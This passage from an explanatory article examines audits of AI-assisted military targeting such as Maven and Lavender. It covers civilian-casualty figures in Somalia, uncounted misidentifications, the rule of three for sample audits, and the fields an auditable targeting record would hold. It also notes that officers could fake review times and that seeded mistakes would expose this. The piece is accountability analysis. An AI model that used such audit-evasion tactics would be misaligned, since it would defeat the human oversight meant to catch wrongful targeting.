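Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more frequent strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

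The change in the share of harmful strikes could easily have arisen by chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The two shares differ by six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

Changes in the rules are an even bigger problem for the comparison. Earlier in 2017, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the Obama administration's near-certainty rule there. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without Maven. The "before" period also includes some months under the looser rules, so the comparison does not cleanly measure their effect either.

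A count of civilian deaths can leave out people killed because they were misidentified. An American strike in September 2016, in the "before" period, killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. If they were fighters, a civilian death toll would not include them, even though the attackers had hit the wrong people.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that it is almost impossible to draw firm conclusions about AI's role while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. He concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, which is fair. The figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir told him that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

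Occasionally both facts become public. In February 2024 a Central Command official said Maven had helped identify targets for a set of strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, while Airwars cited local reports of up to three deaths. One set of strikes is not enough to calculate a rate, but the same two disclosures for every strike in Somalia would have allowed a proper comparison.

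Information about Somalia has since become scarcer. The Nation found that Africa Command used to end its announcements with nearly the same sentence, which said it assessed that no civilians had been hurt. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The United States has acknowledged five of those deaths.

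### Why mistakes go uncounted

In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed three sites near Tokhar in northern Syria and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the strikes had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. The attackers believed they had bombed fighters, so they counted the dead as fighters. Unless someone investigates, a count made this way will confirm the target folder even when the folder is wrong.

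Sometimes the military is wrong even about whether it killed the intended target. In 2016, the US military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for Islamic State, in a strike on a house in Mosul. Police arrested him months later. The strike had killed four civilians, according to the Pentagon.

During the 2019 raid on Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi reports that the military rejected his claim, then opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results. An auditor still can't say whether to record the detection as a success or a mistake.

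A military that investigates only when it receives complaints will miss mistakes nobody reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, outsiders hear about 30 of them, and assessors accept 10 as credible. The official error rate is then 1 percent, although the real rate is 10 percent. If the military closes its assessment office, the official rate falls to zero even if just as many strikes hit the wrong target.

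Audits also lack information about targets that nobody strikes. Staff rarely check whether a reviewer was right to reject a name, so they can't calculate how many mistakes review catches or how many real fighters it wrongly rejects. They also learn little about the people just below the threshold, and they would need that information to decide whether moving it would help.

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of nominations, including rejected ones, whether or not anyone has complained. This is hard in a city under bombardment, but a military that can't verify even a small sample has little basis for claiming to know its error rate.

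### What 300 correct cases can establish

Suppose a military does check 300 randomly chosen nominations and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If auditors check n randomly chosen recommendations and find no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. With 300 checks, the limit is about 1 percent.

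| Verified cases with no mistakes | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

An audit that checks 300 nominations and finds no errors supports a claim that fewer than about 1 percent of nominations are wrong. On a list of 37,000 people, that could still mean up to about 370 mistakes. The Israeli army's reported check of Lavender found errors in about a tenth of cases, so it could not have supported a claim of an error rate anywhere near that low.

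The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every mistake in the sample. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2 percent. Like the Lavender check, the rule covers only the list that staff sampled.

### What an auditable record would contain

An auditor could answer many of these questions if the military saved a few facts about each nomination at the time.

| Entry | What an auditor could learn from it |
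|---|---|
| Score and cut-off | Whether the target was only just above the line, and who had set the line |
| Software version | Whether earlier test results still apply |
| Age of the data | Whether the intelligence was out of date, and who overrode a warning |
| Review time and evidence opened | Whether the reviewer looked at anything beyond the software's output |
| Casualty estimate | Whether forecasts are systematically too low |
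| Outcome | Who died, how anyone established this, and whether it is still unknown |

The record should include rejected nominations and targets that nobody struck. Staff have to be allowed to enter "unknown" as an outcome, or they will go on entering unidentified bodies as fighters. They would also need common terms for how sure they are. Under the 2022 civilian-harm plan, the Joint Staff was to standardise the terms intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty, but the DoD inspector general found that its work might not achieve this. A separate advisory on targeting terminology is classified, and the inspector general's office has released no redacted version.

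Inspectors with security clearances could examine such records and publish only totals, such as the error rate in a random sample or the share of approved targets with expired intelligence. This would address militaries' reasonable objection that the records would reveal sources and methods. The Pentagon's inspector general is already evaluating whether American forces followed the six-phase targeting cycle in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to DoD OIG. With records like these, inspectors could also test whether following the steps had kept the wrong people off the target list.

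Officers might learn to make their records look adequate without reviewing the targets, for example by leaving a file open for ten minutes while they do something else. Inspectors could detect this by adding known mistakes to the queue during exercises and comparing how many each unit catches with the review times it logs.
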